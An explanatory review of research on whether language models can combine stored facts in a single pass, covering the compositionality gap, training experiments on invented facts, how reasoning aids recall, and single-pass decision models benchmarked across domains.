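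A correct answer is harder to interpret, because many texts mention Ono and *Imagine* together. Biran and colleagues wrote 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tried to remove those that a model could answer from such associations. For each model, they dropped any question that it could still answer with part of the question missing, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of *Imagine* is". This removed 10 to 14 percent of the questions, depending on the model. The filter catches guesses based on part of a question, but it would miss an answer that the model had memorised for the whole question.

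### Measuring the gap

The compositionality gap is the share of combinations that a model gets wrong among the questions whose single steps it gets right. Suppose a model faces 100 two-hop questions and knows both facts for 80 of them. If it answers 48 of those 80 correctly, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{80 - 48}{80} = 40\%.$$

The other 20 questions don't count, because the model may fail them simply for want of a fact.

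Ofir Press and colleagues described this gap in 2022. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports that the team asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and that the models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall one at a time.

The measure can exaggerate the problem. *Composition Collapse* (2026) objects that one correct answer doesn't prove that a model can reliably produce the fact again as part of a longer chain. If a model recalled each fact nine times out of ten and combined facts perfectly, it would get 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of pairs right. The measure would then show a gap of 19 percent, even though the model had no difficulty combining facts.

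### Larger models and reasoning models

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models. Each prompt contained ten examples with just an input and an output, such as a book's title and the year its author was born. A new input followed, and the model had to infer the task from the examples. Their widest comparison used four tasks with 100 examples each: give a word's opposite in Spanish, add 100 to a number and double it, name the capital of the country where a park is located, and give the birth year of a book's author.

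| Models | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, an open family, with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |

Larger models clearly did better, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 405 billion parameters did no better than the one with 70 billion. Reasoning also helped, but allowing up to 2,000 reasoning tokens did not close the gap. The comparison between GPT-4o and o4-mini is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published how they differ and both can use external tools.

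These averages hide large differences between tasks. On the full set of 18 tasks, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had gaps ranging from 20 to 100 percent. The correlation between how well it knew a task's single steps and how well it combined them was essentially zero, so a successor could learn many more facts without getting better at combining them.

By January 2026, some models could answer a fair number of two-hop questions without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote new questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts would have connected those two facts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of the two-hop questions right and 34 percent of the three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent and 7 percent, and did better than its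 successor, Opus 4.5.

The three-hop scores are close to what one would expect if each join had the same, independent chance of failing. A two-hop question has one join and a three-hop question has two, so a score of 60 percent on two-hop questions predicts 36 percent on three-hop questions. For Opus 4, the same calculation gives just under 10 percent. The scores are not directly comparable with the gaps in the table, because the questions are different and the scores count all wrong answers, including any caused by a missing fact. Still, 60 percent is high for such contrived questions, and it is the best evidence that some large models combine facts in one pass.

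### Finding the bridge too late

Biran and colleagues studied six Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to see why combining stored facts fails. They copied a model's internal activity at one token and one layer into a second prompt, which instructed the model to describe the copied content. If the model described John Lennon, the copied activity must have contained information about him.

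They could read the bridge entity this way at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine" in 41 to 78 percent of cases, mostly in the early layers. The final answer appeared at the last word of the sentence, in the middle and upper layers. When the 32-layer version of Llama 3 answered correctly, the bridge became readable around layer 9 on average and the answer around layer 14. When the model had both facts stored but answered incorrectly, the bridge became readable later, around layer 12.

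One possible explanation is that the second lookup has to take place in higher layers, which may not store the fact about Lennon's spouse. The lower layers evidently do store facts, because they can look up who performed a song. If the model finds Lennon late, fewer of the useful layers remain for the second lookup.

To test this, the researchers took the activity from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer and let the network continue from there. This let the earlier layers process the information again, much as they would if the model had written down "John Lennon". For 32 to 66 percent of the questions the model had failed, depending on the model and the token, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

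That figure is an upper limit, because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer network has 496 such pairs, and nobody knows in advance which one to use. Timing also doesn't explain all the failures, since in two of the six models the bridge became readable slightly earlier in the failed cases than in the successful ones.

Models can also reach an answer without any visible intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick traced the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's correct answers through its layers. When the model had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite showed up clearly before the translation. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it went from the film to the year with no trace of the director. It tended to take this direct route where a single fixed shift could turn its representation of the input into its representation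 of the answer. Which route it took had little to do with how often it was right. The difference matters for absorption because the direct route may work only for pairings that the model has effectively stored as separate facts, and Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test whether it extends to new ones.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Companies rarely disclose which facts their models have read together, so researchers train small networks on invented facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 relations to others, making 40,000 facts. They trained an eight-layer network on all the facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The questions drew on only 95 percent of the facts, so the network saw the other 5 percent only as separate statements.

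After long training, the network perfectly answered new two-hop questions made from facts it had practised combining. Later it also began to answer questions in which the *first* fact was one it had seen only in isolation. But when the *second* fact was one it had seen only in isolation, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued, even though the network could recall every such fact when asked directly.

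Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the network's layers divide the work. When the network learns "Lennon's spouse is Ono" as a single fact, the lower layers retrieve "Ono" by the middle of the network, and the upper layers only have to output it. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve "Lennon", and the upper layers have to look up his spouse, which they have never learned to do for this fact. In support of this, the researchers found that a simple linear formula could predict the final layer's activity from that of layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less accurately for two-hop questions. This suggests that the upper layers still had substantial computation to do in the two-hop case.

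The account fits what Biran and colleagues saw in large models. It also suggests that the networks in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* failed to chain facts on out-of-distribution tests because of a problem with the second fact.

### What pretraining has to contain

A more natural setting gives a similar result. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy, and attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained versions of GPT-2 on short biographies of everyone. For one group of people, the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The other group appeared only in the biographies, and its members had friends and enemies only within that group.

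The researchers then trained the models to answer two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested them on everyone else. They compared nine ways of presenting the extra material. With the best one, the model correctly answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about the remaining exposed people. For the unexposed people, accuracy was 1 or 2 percent in every condition.

In some conditions the model had also partly forgotten the unexposed people's biographies, because the extra material left less room for them in training. But forgetting can't be the main reason it failed to combine facts about them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a Llama-style network, one version recalled 99 percent of single facts about the unexposed group and still got only 1 percent of the combinations right.

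Two-hop accuracy depended heavily on the form of the training text. When all the texts named the friend before giving the friend's birthday, much as a chain of thought would, accuracy stayed at 2 percent, even for the exposed group. Texts that gave the friend's birthday without the friend's name raised it to 54 percent, and a more compact format without names raised it to 71 percent. Repeatedly reading the intermediate step did not teach the model to do without it. Gradually removing steps in arithmetic worked better, perhaps because the network had to compensate for each missing step.

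The 76 percent figure may overstate how well the model learned to combine facts. Its training text contained combined facts about the people in the test, so it could have memorized some of the answers. Karmim and colleagues suspect that it learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of joining facts. No version of the model learned to answer three-hop questions.

Fine-tuning an existing language model on new facts leads to the same failure. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models recalled all the invented facts they were trained on, but without written steps they combined two of them no better than chance. They could succeed when one of the two was a real fact they already knew. Pretraining may have already made the real fact usable inside a longer question, which a few rounds of fine-tuning fail to do for a new one.

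### The cost of longer chains

A network can learn to answer questions that combine facts in ways it has never seen, if its training has included every fact as part of a longer question. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many training questions this takes. Their larger data set had 500 people in five tiers, each linked to people in the next tier by 20 relations such as "instructor" or "teacher". They trained a small GPT-2 network on all of these links and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", then tested it on combinations they had held back.

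With 100 people in the bottom tier and 20 choices at every step, there are $100 \times 20^k$ possible questions with $k$ hops.

| Hops | Possible questions | Practice questions in the smallest successful run | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

As hops were added, the network needed to see a smaller share of the possible questions, so it was not simply memorising. But each extra hop multiplied the number of practice questions it needed by about ten. The true thresholds may be somewhat lower, because the researchers increased the data in large jumps. With four hops, half as many questions gave 6 percent accuracy. In a smaller world with 250 people and ten relations, three hops took five times as many questions as two, and four hops took 20 times as many.

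The growth comes mainly from the number of possible relation sequences rather than from the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000. Inside the trained network, each person in the chain appeared in a deeper layer than the one before, consistent with the order of lookups that Biran and colleagues found.

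Starting with easy questions sharply reduced the amount of training data needed. A network that trained first on two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, needed 100,000 questions with four hops instead of 2 million. Mixing all the lengths together from the start helped much less. Even with the staged order, the amount of data needed still grew, to twice the original amount for three hops and five times for four. People often write two-hop statements ("her manager's husband"), but four-hop ones are rare, and ordinary text probably contains far too few of them.

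### Closing the gap in small networks

If the problem is that the upper layers lack facts stored in the lower ones, one remedy is to use the same layers twice. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers of their network the same weights as the bottom four, so that the weights used for the first lookup are also used for the second. On invented facts, accuracy rose from near chance to 97 percent when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions, and it reached 84 percent when both facts were new. On real facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79 and 66 percent. A Llama-style network with shared layers scored lower on the real facts, at 74 and 62 percent, but still far higher than a network without shared layers had scored on the invented ones.

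Changing the training data can also work. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept a standard eight-layer network and used an invented world of 200 entities with 20 relations each. As in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 5 percent of the facts never appeared in a two-hop training question. The researchers added a second copy of each individual fact, padded with a meaningless token so that its relation was in the same position as the second relation in a two-hop question. After long training, the network combined the isolated facts perfectly. Without the padded copies, it scored close to zero.

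They then removed one ingredient at a time. Without any two-hop questions in training, the network could not combine facts at all. When they included padded copies of only the isolated facts, the network still could not use those facts in combinations. Padding only some of the isolated facts worked partially, but failed completely in a larger version of the world. The network apparently has to learn how to combine facts from one set and then be trained on the other set in a shared format.

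This result contradicts the claim by Karmim and colleagues that people must appear in combined contexts before a model can reason about them in one pass. At least in a tiny artificial world, the single facts only need to appear in the right position. This probably would not help a large language model, because facts already appear at every position in a sentence in ordinary prose, and large models still fail to combine many of them.

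Another difficulty is that many controlled studies train the network to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. In their data, a standard network answered almost none of these questions, and neither did a looped network, which passes the text through the same layers more than once. They then designed a looped network that passes the bridge entity to the second round as an ordinary token, as if it had written the name down. Two of its three variants were almost perfect when trained on the answers alone. With training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell because the second lookup got worse, although the network could still recall both facts.

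### Does size or exposure do the work?

One reading of the evidence is that larger models slowly learn to combine whatever they know. The shrinking gaps in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 support this, as does Gemini 3 Pro's score on questions that hardly anyone would have written down before. On this reading, later models will gradually stop needing written reasoning for simple combinations of facts.

On the other reading, models learn to use particular facts in particular roles, and larger models seem more capable because they retain more of the combinations in their training text. This reading fits better with the lack of improvement between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. It also fits better with a finding by Yang and colleagues, which Venuto and Venuto cite, that signs of the first lookup grow stronger in larger models while the second lookup hardly improves.

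*Physics of Language Models* (2026) adds a test that puts the facts in the prompt, so stored associations are of little use. Seven short sentences give three people's birth years, link three other people to them by "same year" relations, and include a question about the birth year of one of the linked people. Guessing would be right a third of the time. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50 percent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Yet Llama and OLMo models with a billion parameters could combine more than a quarter of the real facts they knew. The tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that some of the small models' success with real facts came from stored associations.

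However, networks can evidently combine two facts without having seen that exact combination. Those in Yao et al. and Zhang et al. answered thousands of unseen combinations, provided that the second fact had already served as the second step in another question. This condition is much weaker, and text about famous people and places probably meets it often. A later model might therefore answer two-hop questions about John Lennon immediately but still need to write down the bridge when the second fact is about somebody obscure.

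A proper test would teach the same invented facts to models of very different sizes, with some facts appearing in combinations and others only alone. Karmim and colleagues ran a limited version with three sizes of GPT-2. Accuracy on the unexposed people was 1 percent at 124 million parameters and still 1 percent at 774 million. They think more parameters would not help, because size can't supply the missing training signal. But their largest model was smaller than the smallest Llama model that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested. Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether related facts that occur close together in long natural texts could provide that signal.

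## Whether reasoning can make up for missing knowledge

A model that can't combine two facts in a single pass can often do so by reasoning in writing, if it knows both. Thinking also helps language models answer many questions about a single fact, even though a question like where Oasis played their first gig seems to require only recall. This complicates the case for absorption, because a later model could stop needing to think about such questions because its recall improved, not because it absorbed a reasoning skill.

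Whether reasoning can replace learned knowledge depends on why the model lacks an answer. The model may never have learned the fact, may have stored it in its weights but fail to retrieve it when asked directly, or may be able to work it out from other facts. An example of the last case is the test question "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" A model that recalls that Picasso died in 1973 only has to find the album from that year, *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

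### What thinking cannot supply

No amount of thinking can recover a fact that is missing from the weights if nothing else the model has learned bears on it. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, proved this for "arbitrary facts", such as a stranger's birthday, where all candidate answers are equally likely and the answers to other questions offer no clue. Let $A$ be the correct answer to question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model, $T_k$ the transcript of everything the model produces in $k$ calls, and $\hat{R}$ the final answer. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

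$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c) \;\le\; I(A;T_k\mid c) \;\le\; I(A;\hat{p}\mid c).$$

The transcript can't reveal more about the answer than the weights contain, and the final answer can't reveal more than the transcript. This applies equally to long chains of thought and to repeated sampling. With $m$ candidate answers, the chance of an error is at least

$$1 - \frac{I(A;\hat{p}\mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

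A birthday has 365 possible values, so $m$ is 365. If the weights contain no information about the birthday, the formula gives an error rate of at least 88 percent. A blind guess is actually wrong 99.7 percent of the time, so the bound is loose, but more thinking won't lower either number.

Few real facts are this isolated. A model that has never read about the first Oasis gig may still know that the band came from Manchester and guess a Manchester club. When the answer follows from other facts, thinking helps because the model can look them up one at a time. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that writing out intermediate steps reduces the capacity a network needs for a chain of lookups to what it needs for a single lookup.

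Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 without web search on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions like the one about Pink Floyd. GPT-5 answered 15 percent of the questions correctly with thinking set to the minimum and 65 percent when it used an average of 675 reasoning tokens. Part of that gain came from answering more often, since GPT-5 had declined to answer three quarters of the questions at the minimum setting. Among the questions it did answer, accuracy rose from 58 to 81 percent.

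### Telling unstored facts from unreachable ones

A model may answer a question wrongly because the fact is missing from its weights or because the fact is there but hard to retrieve. To distinguish these cases, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asking about each fact in several ways. One fact was that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

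To check whether a model has stored this fact, the researchers showed it the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. In a second version, the passage ended with a question about the bassist. The models had to answer both without thinking, so they couldn't work out the answer from other facts. To check recall, the researchers left out the passage and asked two questions about the bassist's name and two "reverse" questions about the band's name.

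Each model answered every question eight times. If $c_q$ of its answers to question $q$ were correct and $i_q$ were incorrect, its grade was

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}.$$

A fact counted as stored if its grade was above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks, and as known only if its grade was above 0.5 on all four questions.

| Model | Not stored | Stored and recalled directly | Stored but recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled |
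|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23.1% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4% | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5% | 73.2% | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |

(The small remainder consists of facts that a model hadn't stored by this test but got right with thinking.)

Calderon and colleagues estimate that frontier models can reach 10 to 20 percent of the facts only by thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they hadn't stored. This is roughly what one would expect if thinking mostly helps with retrieval.

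Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited. Without thinking, it recalled 85 percent of the stored facts from the popular pages and 63 percent of those from the obscure ones. Thinking added 11 percentage points for the popular pages and 20 for the obscure ones.

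The definitions account for some of the gap between storage and recall. A model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds at either of two tasks with a helpful passage, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly without one. The storage test also doesn't cover the reverse direction, and in larger models without thinking, 40 to 50 percent of the failures were on reverse questions alone. The models recognised the answers to reverse questions in multiple-choice form, so they had evidently stored the connection in some way. The very high storage rates may not hold outside Wikipedia, which AI companies probably make sure to include in their training data.

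In models trained to think, thinking made it more common for a model to get the same question right eight times out of eight. This suggests that thinking does more than make answers more varied, since variety alone could make a correct answer turn up more often but should rarely make all eight correct. In the Gemma models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, getting all eight right became less common. The benefit may therefore depend on training a model to think, although the two groups of models also differ in other ways.

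### Extra computation from empty words

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for the mechanism behind these gains by comparing three hybrid models with thinking on and off. They used 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, a difficult set of short factual questions, and 1,000 simpler ones such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They collected up to 100 answers per question. Thinking raised the share of questions with at least one right answer for every model on both sets, in some cases almost doubling it. Questions that supposedly needed several steps gained no more than the rest, though there were too few of them for a firm comparison.

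One possible explanation is that reasoning tokens help by giving the model more computation, regardless of their content. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. With one attempt per question, accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the simpler questions. With its real reasoning, the model scored about 28 and 57 percent on slightly smaller versions of the two sets. Meaningless text therefore produced much of the gain on a single attempt, but it fell further behind real reasoning when the model had many attempts.

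To check whether the model did better only because developers had trained it more in thinking mode, the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." in that mode. This helped less than the repeated version. For example, the model gave the wrong year for the chemist Mary Engle Pennington's entry into the National Inventors Hall of Fame both without thinking and after one "Let me think," but gave the right year after many repetitions. On SimpleQA, results improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then got worse.

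Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens let a model get around the depth limit of a single forward pass. This is doubtful for filler tokens, which make the computation wider but not deeper. The extra width could help a model search its memory for a name or date, but it wouldn't help it track five cups through a long list of rearrangements. If so, part of the benefit of thinking on factual questions doesn't come from multi-step reasoning, even inside the network.

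### Priming by related facts

Real reasoning must contribute something that filler doesn't. The model's reasoning on these questions rarely contained a derivation, but it often mentioned related facts. Psychologists have long observed that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that something similar happens in the model, which they call factual priming.

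To isolate the effect, the researchers used another model to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed any that repeated the question or stated its answer, then gave the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of about the same length. When the researchers turned thinking on and replaced the model's reasoning with the list of facts, it did as well on the simpler questions as with its full reasoning, which was much longer.

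In one case, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the remaining facts with thinking off. It still got the answer right. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

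It's debatable whether this example shows priming or derivation, because a model that has listed nine kings only has to recall who came next. The filter also kept facts that mentioned the correct answer without identifying it as the answer. A stricter version removed every fact that mentioned the answer. This reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still helped much more than filler did.

### False facts along the way

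A model can also prime itself with false facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 pieces of reasoning per question. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right 41 percent of the time when all the facts were correct and 26 percent when at least one was false. On the simpler questions, the figures were 71 and 32 percent.

Hard questions could explain much of this gap, because they lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts in their reasoning were still correct less often, but the gap was much smaller than in the overall figures. This comparison doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because the researchers didn't insert the false facts themselves, and an attempt that starts badly may produce both.

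Choosing only reasoning in which every fact was correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on the simpler questions. But checking the facts required a web search, so this improvement relied on information from outside the model.

### When longer thinking adds errors

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on FRAMES and two sets of factual questions, without web access, and found that for most models, more thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy.

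Some models also made more errors when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the increase was 25 points, and 95 percent of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. In one case, it first suggested that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then made up supporting details until it was "fairly sure". A few models made fewer errors with more reasoning, mainly because they declined to answer more often.

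These results are compatible with the recall studies, which mostly compared thinking with no thinking. When Zhao and colleagues made the same comparison, thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 20 to 41 percent. It did not help Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which stayed below 5 percent and had probably never stored most of the answers. A modest amount of thinking seems to retrieve most of what a model can retrieve, while further thinking adds little and gives the model more chances to reason its way to a guess.

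Another experiment separated the effect of missing information from that of insufficient thinking. GPT-5 mini answered questions about obscure documents with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41 to 53 percent and halved the share of wrong answers. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 points.

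### Training a model to recall better

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) argue that developers have mostly trained models to reason about mathematics and code, and could also train them to use reasoning to recall stored facts. They trained gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question, and they rewarded it based on whether the answer was right.

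The researchers extracted one answer from each reply and counted it as correct if it contained the right answer. Accuracy rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent on new TriviaQA questions, and from 30.7 to 34.9 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches not used in training. A stricter measure, which requires the reply to match the correct answer exactly, showed larger gains, from 36.5 to 63.6 percent on TriviaQA and from 6.0 to 18.2 percent on Natural Questions. But the model could also improve on that measure by learning to give short answers.

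Training changed the reasoning little. On TriviaQA, its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often just stated the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model suggested Rabindranath Tagore in its reasoning, then answered "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Ma and Hewitt always let the trained model reason before answering, so their results don't show how much training would have improved its answers without reasoning.

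In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer single-fact questions without reasoning first, rewarding each correct answer. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30 to 46 percent for Llama, from 23 to 37 percent for OLMo and from 21 to 34 percent for Qwen. Telling the original models to reason step by step helped less, and so did taking the most common of 32 direct answers.

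The original models could already produce most of these answers, and training mainly turned unlikely correct answers into likely ones. After training, one or two attempts often found the correct answer as reliably as 16 or 32 had before. With 256 attempts, the original models did almost as well as the trained ones. Training brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where the original models were right at most about 5 percent of the time.

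### Better recall can look like absorbed reasoning

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, training replaced a good deal of test-time compute even though the models had no written reasoning to absorb. The models had become better at retrieving single facts, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that they had learned to reason internally.

The same confusion can arise when people compare successive models. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash directly recalled 45 percent of the facts and needed thinking for another 19 percent. Its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, directly recalled 73 percent and needed thinking for only 13 percent. The newer model had stored slightly more facts, but at the older model's rate of recall this would have added only about three points. The remaining 25 points came from better access to stored facts, on questions that do not require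 several steps of reasoning. Direct recall does not always improve with a newer model. GPT-5.2 directly recalled 57 percent of the facts, five points fewer than GPT-5.

Some of this might count as internalization under the definition by Tsilivis and colleagues, which is based only on outputs and speed, because the new model immediately gives an answer that the old one reached by thinking. But this kind of improvement gives a model no advantage on a sum modulo 7 or a new logic puzzle.

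Better recall can raise scores even on questions that need several steps. Suppose a model combines two facts correctly half the time when it recalls both. If it recalls each fact 80 percent of the time, independently of the other, it will answer 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 32 percent of two-hop questions correctly. If a later model recalls each fact 95 percent of the time but is no better at combining them, its score rises to about 45 percent. To find out whether the ability to combine facts has improved, researchers would have to compare the two models on questions whose individual facts both models can reliably recall without written reasoning.

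## Current models with and without reasoning

To tell whether newer models need less written reasoning, researchers have to stop them from writing anything before they answer. Decision models, a type of commercial model that appeared in 2026, make this easier. A decision model such as TypeSafe AI's Jev takes a set of options from the user and returns a probability for each after a single forward pass. It writes no text, so its answers can't depend on written steps.

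### How a decision model works

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, describe a simple way to build one. The prompt contains the facts of a case, a question and a list of options labelled A, B, C and so on. An ordinary language model would go on to write a letter. Here the program runs the network once, reads off its raw score $z_k$ for each letter, and turns the scores into probabilities:

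$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The constant $T$ makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order.

Their "Instant" models always answer this way. Their "AutoThink" models do so only if one option gets a probability of at least 90 percent. Otherwise they write out their reasoning, read the scores again and average the two sets of probabilities, giving the second set three times the weight of the first.

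In one test case, someone asks to export eight records that are under a legal hold. The company's policy sends requests for records under a legal hold to a human reviewer unless they cover fewer than 100 records. Another rule approves small requests from people with few recent exports. In its first pass, an AutoThink model with 27 billion parameters gave "escalate" a 57 percent probability and "approve", the correct answer, 41 percent. It then wrote 159 tokens of reasoning and switched to "approve".

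Reading the answer from a single pass rules out reasoning that leaks into the reply, but not memorised answers or shortcuts.

### Where one pass is enough

*SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) tested 21 models on 2,919 tasks from 11 domains. The table compares three of them on the medium and hard tasks. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, reasoned before answering. GLiDE, an open decision model with 27 billion parameters, answered in one pass. The 4-billion-parameter AutoThink model ran once with thinking always off and once with it always on.

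| Domain | Luna, with reasoning | GLiDE, one pass | AutoThink 4B, thinking off | AutoThink 4B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and common sense | 90.0 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| Sentiment and emotion | 84.8 | 89.6 | 88.0 | 85.8 |
| Judging search results | 76.5 | 70.7 | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| Recognising what a user wants | 79.5 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Safety rules | 75.2 | 79.2 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
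| Checking whether a task is complete | 98.2 | 99.1 | 58.7 | 66.1 |
| Using software tools | 75.8 | 72.2 | 61.9 | 64.5 |
| Using websites | 64.4 | 67.5 | 40.8 | 42.6 |
| Mathematics | 100.0 | 73.3 | 50.8 | 92.5 |
| Science | 91.3 | 70.0 | 58.7 | 70.7 |
| Checking computer code | 88.6 | 62.9 | 55.7 | 61.4 |

One pass is clearly enough for most questions about the tone of a review or general knowledge. Even small decision models came close to Luna on these questions, and thinking helped little or made results slightly worse.

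Decisions about safety rules, tools and websites depended more on the underlying model than on thinking. Li and colleagues compared the smaller and larger versions of four families of decision models. The larger versions scored about 26 points higher on tool use and 24 points higher on websites, while thinking raised AutoThink's scores by only about two or three points. The larger versions all use Qwen3.8-27B, which is also newer than the Qwen3.5 models in the smaller versions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of better training.

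GLiDE trailed Luna by 21 to 27 points in mathematics, science and code. Thinking raised AutoThink's mathematics score by 42 points, compared with a 14-point gain from a larger and newer underlying model. Because the weights were the same with and without thinking, the 42-point gain is strong evidence that AutoThink depends on written steps in mathematics. The effect on code was much smaller, at about six points.

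A single pass can be enough for a task that looks sequential. The hardest tests of task checking required the model to read a log of a simulated household and decide, among other things, whether certain objects were in place every time an appliance came on. The final state wasn't enough to tell, because someone might have moved the objects and put them back. GLiDE got all 20 of these questions right, while Jev got 20 percent. With so few questions, those scores are rough, but GLiDE evidently didn't need to write down each event. This fits the theory that a network can often process a short history in parallel.

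### How far one pass gets in mathematics

The mathematics questions ranged from school problems with at most three steps to problems from AIME, an American competition. Each question had four answer options.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| OpenAI's Decisions API | 74% | 46% | 34% | 30% |
| Jev | 100% | 84% | 63% | 30% |
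| GLiDE, 27 billion parameters | 98% | 86% | 64% | 30% |
| Sieve, 31 billion parameters | 100% | 94% | 66% | 47% |
| StartLux Instant, 4 billion parameters | 98% | 88% | 43% | 40% |
| StartLux AutoThink, 4 billion parameters, thinking when unsure | 98% | 90% | 81% | 47% |

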